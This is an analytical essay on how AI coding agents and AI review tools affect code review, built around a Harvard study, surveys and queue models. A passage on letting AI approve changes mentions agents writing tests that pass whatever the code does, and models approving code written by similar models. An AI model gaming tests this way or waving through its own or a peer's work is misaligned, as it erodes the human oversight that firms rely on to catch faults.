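Shortly before reading the November version, Woodruff had written that most teams with too much code to review start rubber-stamping it, and that teams using AI ship more software that breaks more. He withdrew both claims when he saw the paper. Review at these firms had become slower and more thorough, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, with a slightly negative estimate.

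Woodruff's explanation is that more pull requests are arriving in worse condition and reviewers are catching the mistakes. This fits the evidence well, because bug reports should have gone up if drafts had got worse and reviewers had not responded. Jellyfish had already written about the preliminary version, saying that code quality did not seem to be suffering, though that post covered AI coding tools in general.

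The result also fits other explanations. Drafts may have been no worse than before and reviewers more suspicious, in which case bug reports might fall a little, as the estimate suggests they may have. Or engineers may have used agents to write more tests. Awan found small but consistent improvements on all three measures of testing after developers began working with agents. But more code does not always lead to more careful review. In Awan's study, reviews became less detailed with or without agents.

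Firms resolved 13.7% more issues, so if the number of bug reports stayed the same, reports per resolved issue would have fallen by about 12%. But the estimates for resolved issues and bug reports are both uncertain.

A count of bug reports, like the count of resolved issues, misses small jobs that an agent does on the spot, so it could fall without the software getting any better. Bugs can also take a long time to surface. Woodruff mentions a fix that Microsoft made in July without discovering its consequences until November. For firms that adopted agents in mid-2026, many of the bugs in the new code may not have been found by the end of August, when the data stop.

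The count of bug reports also doesn't reflect how serious each bug is. A misaligned button and a failure that takes the whole shop offline can each be one report. Woodruff points out that a count of bug reports is very different from a count of outages. A firm could receive the same number of reports as before and still have more outages if agents made fewer trivial mistakes and more serious ones.

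## How much reviewing AI tools had taken over

Firms in the Harvard study asked more of their staff to review code, and nearly 80% had also used an AI review tool, which uses a language model to comment on pull requests, by March 2026. People still did most of the reviewing, as AI wrote only 23.3% of review comments and was involved in only 10.8% of pull requests. Slashdot and Pipeline Mag both report these figures from the August version of the study.

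### How an AI review tool works

Suppose the engineer with the delivery-address change works at a firm that uses one of these tools. When she opens her pull request, GitHub notifies the tool, which fetches the lines she added and removed. Microsoft (2025) describes an assistant that automatically joins each new pull request as a reviewer.

The changed lines are rarely enough to judge a change. Her code may look fine even though the program that prints shipping labels still uses the old address format. A good tool therefore gives the model more to read, such as the rest of the changed files and any code that uses the functions she altered. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the Copilot reviewer has a memory and can call other tools while it works, which would let it search for the label program.

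The firm can also supply written rules. The shop's rules might require a test for every new field and forbid customer addresses in log files. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* describes a tool that follows the style guides stored with the code.

The model drafts comments, and the tool attaches each one to the line it concerns. A comment might point out that a form rejects addresses without a postcode, although some countries don't use postcodes. Atlassian's tool lets the author apply its suggested corrections with one click. If a comment is wrong, she can dismiss it.

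The model has no access to decisions that nobody wrote down. If the shop's managers agreed over lunch to stop delivering abroad, the comment about foreign postcodes wastes her time. Microsoft uses its assistant for repetitive or easily overlooked problems and leaves higher-level concerns to people.

An AI comment usually doesn't count as an approval. Many firms configure their repositories to block a merge until a person has approved the change. A mistaken approval can put faulty code in front of customers, while a mistaken comment wastes a minute or two of the author's time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) cites two sets of guidelines that require human review of every pull request. One is from OWASP, which publishes advice on software security, and the other is from Debian, a volunteer-built operating system.

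As long as a person has to approve the change, a tool saves time mostly by getting problems fixed before that person reads it. In the earlier example, the engineer's pull request spent nine days in review because her colleague first read it on Thursday and then asked for another test. If a tool had pointed out the missing test when she opened the pull request on Monday, she could have added it that afternoon and he could have approved the change on Thursday. This would have cut the review from nine days to three, although it would have saved him only ten minutes of work. She would still have waited until Thursday, because that wait depended on how busy he was.

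### What the study's figures count

Accounts differ on what the 10.8% figure means. Pipeline Mag writes that AI tools "appeared on" 10.8% of pull requests. Slashdot, quoting Ars Technica, says AI agents were "responsible for" 23.3% of review comments and 10.8% of pull requests, which could also mean that agents wrote those pull requests.

Pipeline Mag's reading of the 10.8% figure is more likely to be right, because both accounts give the figure while discussing AI review. Woodruff, summarising the November version, also writes that humans still do most of the "reviews and comments", which sounds like a description of the same two measures. The size of the figure doesn't settle the question, because 10.8% would also be believable as the share of pull requests written by agents at established firms. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports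 that agents started 17% of pull requests on GitHub in March 2026.

On that reading, AI writes about 2.2 times as many comments (0.233 / 0.108) on a pull request where it takes part as an average pull request receives from people and AI together. If 1,000 pull requests received 4,000 comments, AI would have written 932 comments on 108 pull requests, or about 8.6 on each. People would have written the other 3,068, about three per pull request. If people commented equally on all of them, AI would account for nearly three quarters of the comments on the pull requests where it took part.

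Pull requests with AI comments must average at least two and a half times as many comments as those without, no matter how people spread their own comments across pull requests. The tools may comment more than necessary, or teams may turn them on for their biggest and most difficult changes, so the higher average doesn't show that AI finds more problems than people do.

Although 80% of firms had used AI review, it figured in only 10.8% of pull requests. The two figures can differ this much because a firm counts as having used AI review even if one team tried it on one project and then gave up. If the firms that had used a tool opened 80% of all the pull requests, AI figured in 13.5% of theirs. Jellyfish's *The Real Impact of AI Code Review Agents*, which covers 400 companies from May to July 2025, found that most teams were still experimenting. Many may not have got much further by March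 2026.

The figures probably understate how much AI contributed to review. A tool may read a pull request, find nothing wrong and leave no comment. Pipeline Mag mentions that the AI reviewer at Wealthfront, an investment company, had nothing to say about most pull requests. If the economists counted only pull requests with a visible AI comment, they missed these reviews, along with any private use of AI. Newman and colleagues found that reviewers use AI to understand pull requests and decide where to focus, as well as to write comments. If a reviewer asks a chatbot to explain a change and then writes the comment herself, GitHub's records don't show that she used AI.

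Woodruff gives the November version's figure for the share of firms that had adopted AI review tools, 79.1%, but doesn't update the other two figures, so the 23.3% and 10.8% are for March 2026. Rojas reports that by September, agents were starting more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub. AI review may have grown too, so the March figures are a poor guide to how much firms use it now.

These figures don't measure how AI review tools affect review time. To estimate this effect, Chen and Stratton would have to compare early and late adopters of AI review, as they did for coding agents. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because firms with the longest review queues have the most reason to try a tool.

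AI review tools were involved in only 10.8% of pull requests, which limits how much they could have changed the average review time directly. If those pull requests were otherwise typical and AI had halved the review time of every one, the average over all pull requests would have fallen by only about 5%. The tools probably didn't cause much of the slowdown either. To produce the whole 49% increase in the August version, they would have had to make each of those pull requests take five and a half times as long. Because AI did only a small part of the reviewing, the slow reviews in the study don't show how fast review would be if AI did a large part of it.

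### Whether the tools speed up review

Better evidence comes from companies that measured what happened when they used AI in review. Researchers spent ten months following the use of a GPT-4-based review tool at Beko, a multinational electronics company where 238 developers had access to it. They analysed 4,335 pull requests, some with automated review and some without, from three projects. RDEL's *How do AI code reviews impact engineering teams?*, a newsletter summary of the study, reports that developers implemented 73.8% of the automated comments.

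That is a high share for a model now several generations old, and it suggests that at most about a quarter of the comments were noise. But the Beko researchers also found that the average time to close a pull request rose 42%, from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, with different trends in the three projects. Nobody assigned the tool at random, so it may not have caused the whole increase. Still, acting on comments takes time, so developers can find most of them worth acting on and take longer to finish.

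The share of comments that developers act on is also a limited measure of quality. Renaming a variable counts as much as preventing a double charge to a customer's card. More importantly, the share depends only on the comments the tool posted. If the author acts on nine of ten comments, the tool scores 90%, even if it missed twenty other faults in the same code. Researchers call the share of comments that are correct "precision" and the share of real faults that the tool finds "recall". To measure recall, someone has to know what the faults are. GitHub says it tests Copilot's reviewer on known code issues. In live use, it also tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and whether authors resolve flagged issues before merging, but these measures don't cover what the reviewer missed.

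*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes an experiment that gives stronger evidence on time, though for a different kind of tool. After a human reviewer wrote a comment, AI proposed a patch, meaning code to fix the problem. From October 17 to November 21, 2024, engineers in the test group saw these patches and a control group did not. The time reviewers spent looking at a change rose by 5.5%, and so did the time changes spent waiting on review, although the patches were meant to save work. Both increases were statistically significant. Total time, including the author's revisions, rose by 3%, which was not significant.

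Engineers said in interviews that reviews slowed down because reviewers felt responsible for checking the AI's patch as well as their colleague's code, which gave them more to read. The slowdown disappeared after the company showed the patches only to the code's author and collapsed them for reviewers. Models have improved a lot since 2024, but even a correct patch takes time to read if the reviewer feels obliged to check it.

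This suggests that AI review works best before a human reviewer gets involved. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring authors to complete rounds of AI review before submitting a pull request. Pipeline Mag argues that an AI checker addresses the volume of code when the real problem is the quality of the drafts. That criticism is fair for a tool that adds comments to a queue, but much less so for one that authors use to improve their drafts before anyone else sees them.

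Newman and colleagues also offer the broadest evidence on whether AI review helps people keep up. They interviewed 24 developers with heavy reviewing loads, then surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company, presumably Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work. The survey ran from July 29 to August 21, 2026, so it covers much newer tools than the Beko study. Developers reported that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it were no less likely to struggle with the volume of pull requests.

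The researchers conclude that AI review alone is not enough. The survey supports this only weakly, because the developers with the most to review are probably the most likely to use AI review, which could hide a real benefit. Only 9% of the people they emailed responded, and those with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to respond.

Another of their results suggests one reason a useful tool might not save time. Asked how their work had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI, 71% of respondents said their reviews now focused more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed, and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a pull request solves the right problem. If AI deals with missing tests and unclear names, and reviewers use the time to ask whether the shop should store second addresses at all, the software may improve while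 review takes as long as before.

Vendors report larger effects. Jellyfish turned on the review tool Cursor Bugbot for 18 of its own engineers and found that they got more than twice as many pull requests through. If they wrote no more code than before, as Jellyfish also says, the average pull request must have contained less than half as much code. Smaller changes are easier to review, so this may be a real improvement, but the engineers weren't producing twice as much software. Jellyfish warns that more pull requests don't necessarily mean more productivity.

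AI took over much more of the reviewing at the company with the "2x mandate". *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that automated review covered more pull requests than human review soon after the mandate began. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The company reached its target after ten months. So a firm can handle much more code when AI does a lot of the review, at least for a while. It is less clear how useful the human approvals still were, because an approval without comment may mean that the tool had already dealt with every problem or that the reviewer barely looked.

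### Letting AI approve changes

If people are approving changes they have barely read, a firm might reasonably ask why its engineers must still wait for that approval. Some companies have already stopped requiring human review. Newman and colleagues cite StrongDM, which instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". A more modest proposal is to let AI approve low-risk changes alone and send the others to people. The shop might accept an AI approval for a corrected sentence on its help page but require a human one for any change that affects payments or passwords or deletes customer data.

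The queue formula from the previous section shows why AI approvals are attractive. In that example, reviewers were using 86.4% of their reviewing time, and a pull request that needed one hour of work spent about 7.4 hours in review. If AI approvals removed a tenth of the reviewers' work, they would be using about 78% of their time, and the same pull request would spend 4.5 hours in review, almost 40% less. Risky changes that people still checked would also spend less time in review, and reviewers might read them more carefully if they had fewer trivial ones to review.

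Many projects already let low-risk changes through without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined public projects on GitHub. In projects that merge some pull requests without review, the rate of unreviewed merges for agent-written changes was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rate varied only between 8% and 14%. The study suggests that projects decide which agent-written changes to review by how risky they seem. An AI check is an improvement for changes that nobody would otherwise review.

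Low-risk changes are hard to identify. A one-line edit to a time limit can take down the checkout page. A bad test can also do harm, even though customers never run it, because a firm relies on its tests to catch mistakes in later changes. If an agent writes a test that passes whatever the code does, the firm loses some of that protection and has no obvious way to notice. The 69% figure for tests is therefore more worrying than it looks, especially where the same agent wrote the code being tested.

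Using one model to check another's work raises a similar concern and is already common. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote. The survey's sponsor sells separate review tools, so it benefits if firms worry about this.

An agent can fail to handle an empty field on one attempt and handle it on the next. A second look at the code, even by the same model, has a good chance of catching this kind of slip. But if the model wrongly treats every country as having postcodes when it writes the code, it will probably do the same when it reviews the code, and it may even approve a test that expects the wrong behavior.

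Suppose agents write 100 faulty changes, and a reviewing model catches none of the faults that come from misunderstandings it shares with the agents and 80% of the rest. If it shares no misunderstandings, 20 faulty changes get through. If shared misunderstandings cause half the faults, 60 get through. These numbers are invented, but they show that a reviewer's general success rate can be a poor guide to how well it checks code by a similar model. A model from another company should help, though perhaps less than hoped, because different models are trained on much of the same public code. Both models may also be working from the same vague Jira issue. Human colleagues share misunderstandings too, but they might remember that a customer in Hong Kong complained about the postcode field last year.

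This is also why a high share of useful comments doesn't justify letting a tool approve changes. A person who reads the code afterwards may still catch a fault that the tool missed. Without that person, every serious fault the tool misses goes into the product unless a test catches it. A tool that approves changes therefore needs high recall on serious faults, whereas precision matters most for one that only comments. The 73.8% from Beko is closer to precision.

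Taking people out of review would also have slower effects. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, half of respondents said that code review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, and 28% disagreed. Simple changes help new engineers learn an unfamiliar system, and firms already give most reviews to people who are familiar with the code. If AI approves all the simple changes, a firm could shorten its queue now but later have fewer people who know the code well enough to review the difficult ones.

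Woodruff is concerned that managers won't notice what they have lost. A dashboard shows the same drop in time to approval whether a firm gives reviewers smaller changes and better tests or lets one model sign off on another's work. Few firms seem well prepared to tell the difference. In the LeadDev survey, only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

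The case for AI approval is strongest where a mistake would show up quickly and the team could undo it in minutes. Even then, a firm can check the AI's judgment by having people reread a random sample of the changes it approved. If they reread 300 and find no serious fault, the true rate of serious faults is probably below 1%. A firm that merges 1,000 such changes a month could still be letting through nearly ten serious faults, so it might want a larger sample before extending AI approval to anything important.

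## What engineers say slows review

Chen and Stratton could work out from GitHub's time stamps how long a pull request waited, but not why. They also conducted 21 interviews. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer from one of them but doesn't explain how the economists chose the interviewees. This matters because engineers with a complaint about code review may be more willing to talk about it.

### A junior engineer's account

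The junior engineer's project had only one senior approver, who looked at the engineer's work about once a week. The engineer said colleagues could produce commits very fast, but "code review was still the bottleneck".

When code is reviewed once a week, an agent's speed hardly affects how long approval takes. Suppose the senior engineer reads the junior's pull requests every Friday. A pull request submitted at a random time waits three and a half days on average. If the senior engineer asks for a change, an agent may make it within the hour, but the pull request then waits until the following Friday. One round of revision brings the average to ten and a half days, and two rounds to seventeen and a half. An engineer who takes two days to make each revision by hand gets approval on the same Friday as one who uses an agent.

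The company had also begun to require senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. It is unclear from Pipeline Mag's account whether this rule is why only one person could approve the junior's work. If so, the company slowed its own reviews in response to bad code. The project may instead have always had a single approver, in which case agents sent more work to someone who was already short of time.

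The delay in this case could therefore come from more pull requests, drafts that need more repair or stricter rules, and it may well come from all three. An interview is a good way to learn that such a rule exists and how it works from day to day, but not to find out how common it is. Even if the economists had picked 21 engineers at random and asked each about approval rules, one report of such a rule would be compatible with a true share anywhere from almost zero to nearly a quarter. It is also impossible to tell from the interview how many days the rule adds.

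Engineers who know agents well also describe review as a bottleneck. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, said in a June 2026 talk that writing code, writing tests and refactoring rarely slow her team down anymore. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that verification, code review and security had replaced them as bottlenecks. Because her team builds a coding agent, inexperience with agents is unlikely to explain why review slows it down.

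Accounts conflict on whether Amazon introduced a rule like the one in the interview, so Amazon doesn't count as a second confirmed case. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays a Financial Times report on an internal email about the site's poor availability. According to that report, a briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with generative AI, and junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had no such sign-off requirement.

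Many other companies may have had a reason to tighten their rules. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, describes a report suggesting that AI code has caused outages at four in five organisations. That figure doesn't measure how many of them then changed their rules on who may approve code.

Requiring an extra approval for only a few changes could cause much of a rise in average review time. The engineer who blogs as apenwarr argues that every layer of review makes work ten times slower, and that companies add layers anyway because mistakes do more damage as a company grows. The factor of ten is a rule of thumb, not a measurement. But if it were right, an extra layer on one pull request in eighteen would raise the average review time by 50%, about as much as the increase in the August version.

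### More pull requests, worse drafts or stricter rules

The table sets out which of the study's findings one would expect if only one of the three explanations were true.

| Finding after firms adopted agents | Only more pull requests | Only worse drafts | Only stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer wait for a reviewer | Expected | Expected, because revisions use up reviewers' time | Expected if fewer people may approve |
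| Changes requested on a larger share of pull requests | Not expected | Expected | Expected |
| More comments per pull request | Not expected | Expected | Expected |
| Larger share of workers reviewing | Expected | Expected | Not expected if only senior staff may review |

The number of pull requests can't be the whole explanation for slow review. More pull requests can produce a long queue by themselves, especially when reviewers are already busy, but a long queue gives reviewers no reason to ask for more revisions. If anything, it gives them a reason to ask for fewer. Bigger pull requests might have drawn more comments and requests for changes, but the average size of pull requests did not change significantly.

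Woodruff reports that in the November version, Chen and Stratton estimate a 43.4% rise in review labour and a 22.7% fall in coding labour. Pull requests rose 35.7%, so review labour per pull request rose only about 6%. If the estimate is a fair guide to hours worked, reviewers were busier mainly because they had more pull requests to review. Much worse drafts would probably have raised review labour per pull request by more, although whoever opens a pull request does most of the repair.

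Worse drafts would explain the comments and the requests for changes, and engineers have described how a draft of ordinary size could get worse. A team at Google Cloud writes about "approval fatigue", in which developers are constantly asked to approve small things, such as an improved line or an adjusted tool call, and start clicking "Approve" by reflex. Developers seem to give these approvals while the agent is still working, before a colleague sees the pull request. An author who approves without looking may submit code that nobody has read, leaving the reviewer to find mistakes that the author would once have caught.

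Reviewers may also send back well-written code because the idea behind it was poor. Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineering time was expensive. Now that anyone can go from an idea to code, Gill said, review is the only check left. CodeRabbit sells review tools, so it benefits if customers agree. If Gill is right, some change requests concern features that nobody should have started, and agents that write better code would not reduce those requests.

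Spotify may be a counterexample to the claim that drafts have gotten worse. According to Pipeline Mag, Spotify argues that agent-written pull requests are not riskier because its rework rate is flat. Pipeline Mag fairly objects that rework and changes requested are different measures. If rework means fixing code after the merge, careful reviewers could keep the rate flat even as the drafts they receive get worse.

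Stricter review rules can also explain the rise in comments and requests for changes, even if the quality of the drafts hasn't declined. A senior engineer who must approve every AI-generated change may formally return code that a colleague would have approved with a friendly remark. The growing share of workers who review code is some evidence against this explanation, since fewer people would review if only senior staff were allowed to. But if a firm added senior approval to its ordinary reviews, more people would take part.

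Pipeline Mag also cites a study of GitHub developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in which the gains from AI also shrink between writing code and releasing software. Pipeline Mag argues that a similar pattern in different data is harder to explain by policy alone. That seems right for rules that one company adopts after one outage. The argument is less persuasive if many projects tightened their rules at about the same time, as they might have once agents became common.

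According to the junior engineer, bad code led to the rule, so worse drafts were partly responsible for stricter rules at that company. The distinction between bad drafts and strict rules still matters to a manager. If the drafts are still bad, the firm needs better agents or more careful authors, but if they have improved and the rule is no longer needed, the firm can shorten its queue by relaxing it.

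To tell whether drafts got worse or review rules got stricter, researchers would have to hold one of them constant. They could take pull requests from before and after adoption, hide the dates and every sign of who or what wrote the code, and ask the same reviewers to judge them all by the same standard. The drafts had got worse if the reviewers returned 13% of the old ones and 25% of the new ones, whereas an equal share of returns would mean the standard had changed.

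A larger study could use the dates on which firms changed their rules. On GitHub, a project can list its required reviewers in a file, and the code history records every edit to that file. If requests for changes rose as soon as a firm adopted agents, months before it tightened any rule, worse drafts would be the more likely cause. A jump in the month of a new rule would suggest that the rule caused it. Firms that adopted agents but never changed their rules would be especially useful. The dates would not show whether reviewers had become more suspicious of AI-generated code without any new rule, so the blind comparison would still be the better test.

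### What developers report in surveys

LeadDev's 2026 survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 325 of whom completed every question. Kerner reports that 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, which is close to the increases in the Harvard study.

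Answers about speed were more mixed. While 38% of respondents said review cycles had slowed, 25% said they had sped up, and more than a third reported neither. This is compatible with the study's large average increase, because long delays at some firms can raise the average even if review at many others has barely changed.

Who paid for a survey seems to matter. CodeRabbit sponsored LeadDev's survey. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers one that the research firm Coleman Parkes conducted for Undo, a company that works on tracing software failures to their causes. In the Undo survey, the main bottleneck had moved to debugging, code comprehension and maintenance. In each survey, the main problem was one that the sponsor's product addresses. Both results may be honest, since a team can struggle with review and debugging at once, but neither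 survey is a good basis for ranking the two.

The wording of a question can matter just as much. In a 2026 survey by the software company BairesDev, which Kerner also cites, 67% of developers said they spend more time reviewing AI-generated code than they did a year earlier. That figure doesn't measure how much harder review has become, because the amount of AI-generated code has also grown. In the same survey, the share of developers who use AI to write at least half of their code rose from 12% to 42% in a year. Developers would spend more time reviewing AI-generated code even if each change took no longer than before, and they might be spending less time on code that colleagues wrote by hand.

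Developers can also feel more productive while review gets slower. For a 2025 report, Google's DevOps Research and Assessment team surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Ninety percent said they used AI at work, and more than 80% said it had made them more productive, according to Scientific American. The same article describes developers who spend extra hours sorting out AI-generated mistakes. An engineer who drafts code in half the time may be right to report a gain, even if a colleague then spends the afternoon working out what the code does.

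On fatigue, the Google Cloud team cites Quantum Workplace research in which frequent AI users were 45% more likely than non-users to experience high burnout. AI may not cause the burnout, because overworked people have the most reason to use it. The research also compares AI users with non-users, but a growing review queue most affects reviewers, who may not use AI at all.

In LeadDev's survey, 14% said their organisations have clear, consistently applied standards, 42% said their organisations apply guidelines inconsistently, and another 42% said each team decides for itself. A strict company-wide rule like the one in the interview is therefore probably unusual, though some teams may set strict rules of their own.

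LeadDev's 377 respondents chose whether to answer a survey about AI code review, and engineers whose reviews were going smoothly may have skipped it, so the 45% who named review capacity may be an overestimate. With a random sample of that size, the figure would be accurate to within about five percentage points. Even a perfect sample would show only how many engineers think review has slowed, and measuring the delay itself requires records like those of Jellyfish.

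### Whether reviewers wave code through

A reviewer with too many pull requests could also approve them without reading them properly. Before he read the November version, Woodruff believed most teams end up doing this. He had argued, based on teams he had seen and vendors' studies, that once output triples, reviewing either takes up all of an engineer's time or becomes a formality.

Some of LeadDev's results support him. In its survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. But that review is often shallow. 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system. Gill says "people skim" because nobody can read so much code line by line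 and still do the rest of the job.

Woodruff withdrew his claim about most teams because reviews at the study's firms took longer and drew more comments. These findings are weaker evidence against the claim than they seem, because a pull request can wait two weeks and then get a ten-second glance, and AI review tools may have written many of the additional comments. The share of pull requests with changes requested nearly doubled, which is stronger evidence, since reviewers who approve code without reading it don't request changes more often. The estimate of review labour also counts against the claim, because labour per pull request would have fallen if most reviewers had stopped reading.

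But these are averages over hundreds of firms. If a fifth of the firms had halved their comments per pull request, an average increase of about 61% at the rest would still produce the 38.6% average increase in the November version. So the study is good evidence against the claim that most of these teams rubber-stamp code, but not against the claim that some do.

Woodruff was also writing about output that triples, whereas pull requests at the study's firms rose by a little over a third. At the company with the "2x mandate", where each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, people increasingly approved changes without comment. That is only one company, and AI did much of its reviewing. Still, it suggests that reviewers may read more carefully when the load grows a little and stop doing so when it grows a lot. If so, the firms in the study could reach that point later.

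Skimming does the least harm when reviewers know which changes they can safely skim, but 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which ones need deeper scrutiny. The Google Cloud team attaches an AI-generated guide to every pull request that summarizes what changes, what might break and how risky the change is. This could help reviewers spend their time on the payment code instead of the help page, if the guide's risk assessment is accurate.

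Few companies can tell if their reviewers stop reading carefully. In LeadDev's survey, 24% of respondents said their organisations track no code review metrics, and only 22% said they track defects that reach production.

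## The authors' model of the bottleneck and its forecast

Chen and Stratton's paper includes a model of software production that connects faster coding with slower review. In the November version, they also use simulations to forecast how much software firms will produce by 2031. The model builds on an older idea in economics that many products need several complementary steps, meaning that more of one step is worth little without more of the others.

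### Why one fast step isn't enough

An engineer describes a typical case in *The Velocity Paradox*. Code that would have taken a week to write took an afternoon, but testing and merging it still took weeks. Coding was about ten times faster, but if testing and merging took three weeks, the whole job took only a little over a fifth less time.

The same arithmetic applies to a firm's total labour. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), writing and testing code makes up roughly 25–35% of software development work. The rest is review, debugging, meetings, documentation and understanding what the software has to do. If agents made writing and testing 44% faster and the firm spread the saved time over every step, it would finish 8–12% more software. Even if writing and testing took no time, the gain would be 33–54%.

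That calculation assumes people can move freely between steps. Goldratt's theory of constraints covers the case where they can't, and *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* applies it to code review. Suppose a firm's engineers can write 12 changes a week, its reviewers can check 10 and its testers can test 15, so the firm finishes 10. If agents let the engineers write 17, the firm still finishes 10, and unreviewed changes pile up faster. If it then doubles its review capacity to 20, it finishes 15, because testing has become the slowest step. The slowest step need not be a person. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives the examples of one machine on a production line and one overloaded intake service in software.

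Real firms are usually in between, because extra effort at one step can partly make up for a shortage at another. For example, an engineer who tests her own work carefully saves her reviewer some time. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* estimates it at 0.25 for AI and human effort. If AI became 10% cheaper relative to people, firms would use only about 2.5% more of it for each unit of human effort.

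A standard formula turns that number into output. With an elasticity of 0.25 and two equally important steps,

output = (½ × coding⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

Output is 1 when coding and review are both 1. Raising coding alone by 44% raises output by about 14%, and even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%. Raising both by 44% raises output by 44%. The 14% is close to the 13.7% rise in resolved issues in the November version, but this is largely luck, because the equal weights are arbitrary and the estimated elasticity is between AI and people rather than between coding and review.

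Small losses at each stage can also add up to a large one, even when no single stage looks like a serious obstacle. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* puts the pass-through from one stage to the next at about 0.75. At that rate, a 44% gain in code would shrink to about 31% after one stage, 23% after two and 17% after three.

### Coding and review in the model

Chen and Stratton cite the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 described production in which a mistake at one step can ruin the work done at all the others. The quality of each step therefore matters as well as the quantity. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI changes both the quantity and the quality of what engineers produce, and either change can create a bottleneck in review.

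In the model, AI changes "intermediate outputs", which here are mostly drafts, meaning code that an engineer has written and nobody has approved. An agent lets an engineer produce more drafts in an hour. Each one has to be reviewed, so review work grows even if the drafts are as good as before. If they are also worse, each one needs more comments and revision. The two effects multiply, so a firm with 20% more drafts that each need 50% more reviewing has 80% more reviewing to do.

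The two effects can also cancel out. An agent that doubled the number of drafts but halved the reviewing each one needed would leave reviewers with the same amount of work. In this model, whether AI creates a bottleneck in review therefore depends on how good the drafts are.

Woodruff writes that, under the economists' model, the additional pull requests are of lower quality. But nobody graded the pull requests directly, and stricter rules could also explain why reviewers returned more of them.

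### An example with a queue

A simple queue shows how differently the same increase can affect two firms. The example is only an illustration and is not part of Chen and Stratton's model. If pull requests arrive at random and reviewers can handle a certain number a week,

average weeks in review = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

This is the earlier queue formula in different units. Capacity in the table is always 10 reviews a week, and the number of pull requests always rises by 23%, as in the August version.

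| Example | Pull requests a week | Reviews a week, including repeats | Average time in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers with time to spare | 5.88 to 7.23 | 5.88 to 7.23 | 1.2 to 1.8 working days |
| Busy reviewers | 8 to 9.84 | 8 to 9.84 | 2.5 to 31 working days |
| Time to spare, with rework | 5.88 to 7.23 | 6.64 to 9.04 | 1.7 to 6.5 working days |

For the reviewers with time to spare, the average rises by 49%, the same as the measured increase in the August version. (The example starts at 5.88 to produce this match.) For the busy reviewers it rises more than twelvefold, because their spare capacity falls from two reviews a week to almost none. In practice the queue would take years to get that long, and well before then people would work late, skim or submit less.

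Rework adds to the load. If each pull request that a reviewer sends back needs exactly one more review, the average pull request needs 1.13 reviews when 13% are sent back and 1.25 when 25% are. That increase, together with the 23% rise in pull requests, raises the total number of reviews by about 36%. The average time in review then nearly quadruples, not counting the time authors spend on revisions.

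That is far more than the 49% at real firms, so if rework is this common, their reviewers must have had more spare time before agents arrived, using only about 42% of their capacity. But firms also added reviewers. If the 14% rise in the share of workers who review added 14% to capacity, the starting figure would be about 64%. The 49% is therefore a poor guide to how close reviewers are to their limit, which a firm would have to measure for itself.

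### Moving people from coding to review

Slower review reduces what a firm finishes only if it takes up people's time. Woodruff reports the November version's estimates that coding labour fell 22.7% and review labour rose 43.4%, which give an idea of how much time moved from coding to review.

These firms were writing 44% more code with about three quarters as much coding labour, which is about 86% more code per unit of coding labour. Agents therefore raised coding productivity by far more than 44%, and firms used part of the gain to move people into review. Review became less productive, with about 21% fewer issues resolved per unit of review labour.

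If every hour that left coding had gone into review, coding would have fallen from about 66 of every 100 hours spent on coding and review to about 51 after adoption, and engineers would be spending almost as much time reviewing as coding. That share for review seems high, and some of the hours probably went elsewhere. If review had started at 20 of every 100 hours, it would have grown to about 29 while coding fell from 80 to 62, leaving nine or ten hours for planning, meetings and other work.

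The rise in review labour fits the rework example quite well. Pull requests rose 35.7% in the November version. If the share sent back also rose from 13% to 25%, as it did in the August version, and a repeat review takes half as long as a first one, total review work would rise by 43%. The close match with the estimate is partly chance, because the time for a repeat review is a guess and the two versions have different samples. Still, more pull requests and more repeat reviews could account for all the additional labour without any single review taking longer.

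### More reviewers or better drafts

In the example without rework, the reviewers with time to spare could absorb the additional pull requests if the firm increased their capacity by about 13.5%. Firms in the August version added almost exactly that much by headcount, but review still slowed by half. Perhaps the new reviewers got through less work than the existing ones, or rework took up the added capacity.

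With rework, the same firm would need about 28% more review capacity. It would do better to improve the drafts so that reviewers return only 13% of pull requests, as they did before. That would cut the average time in review from 6.5 working days to about three without adding reviewers.

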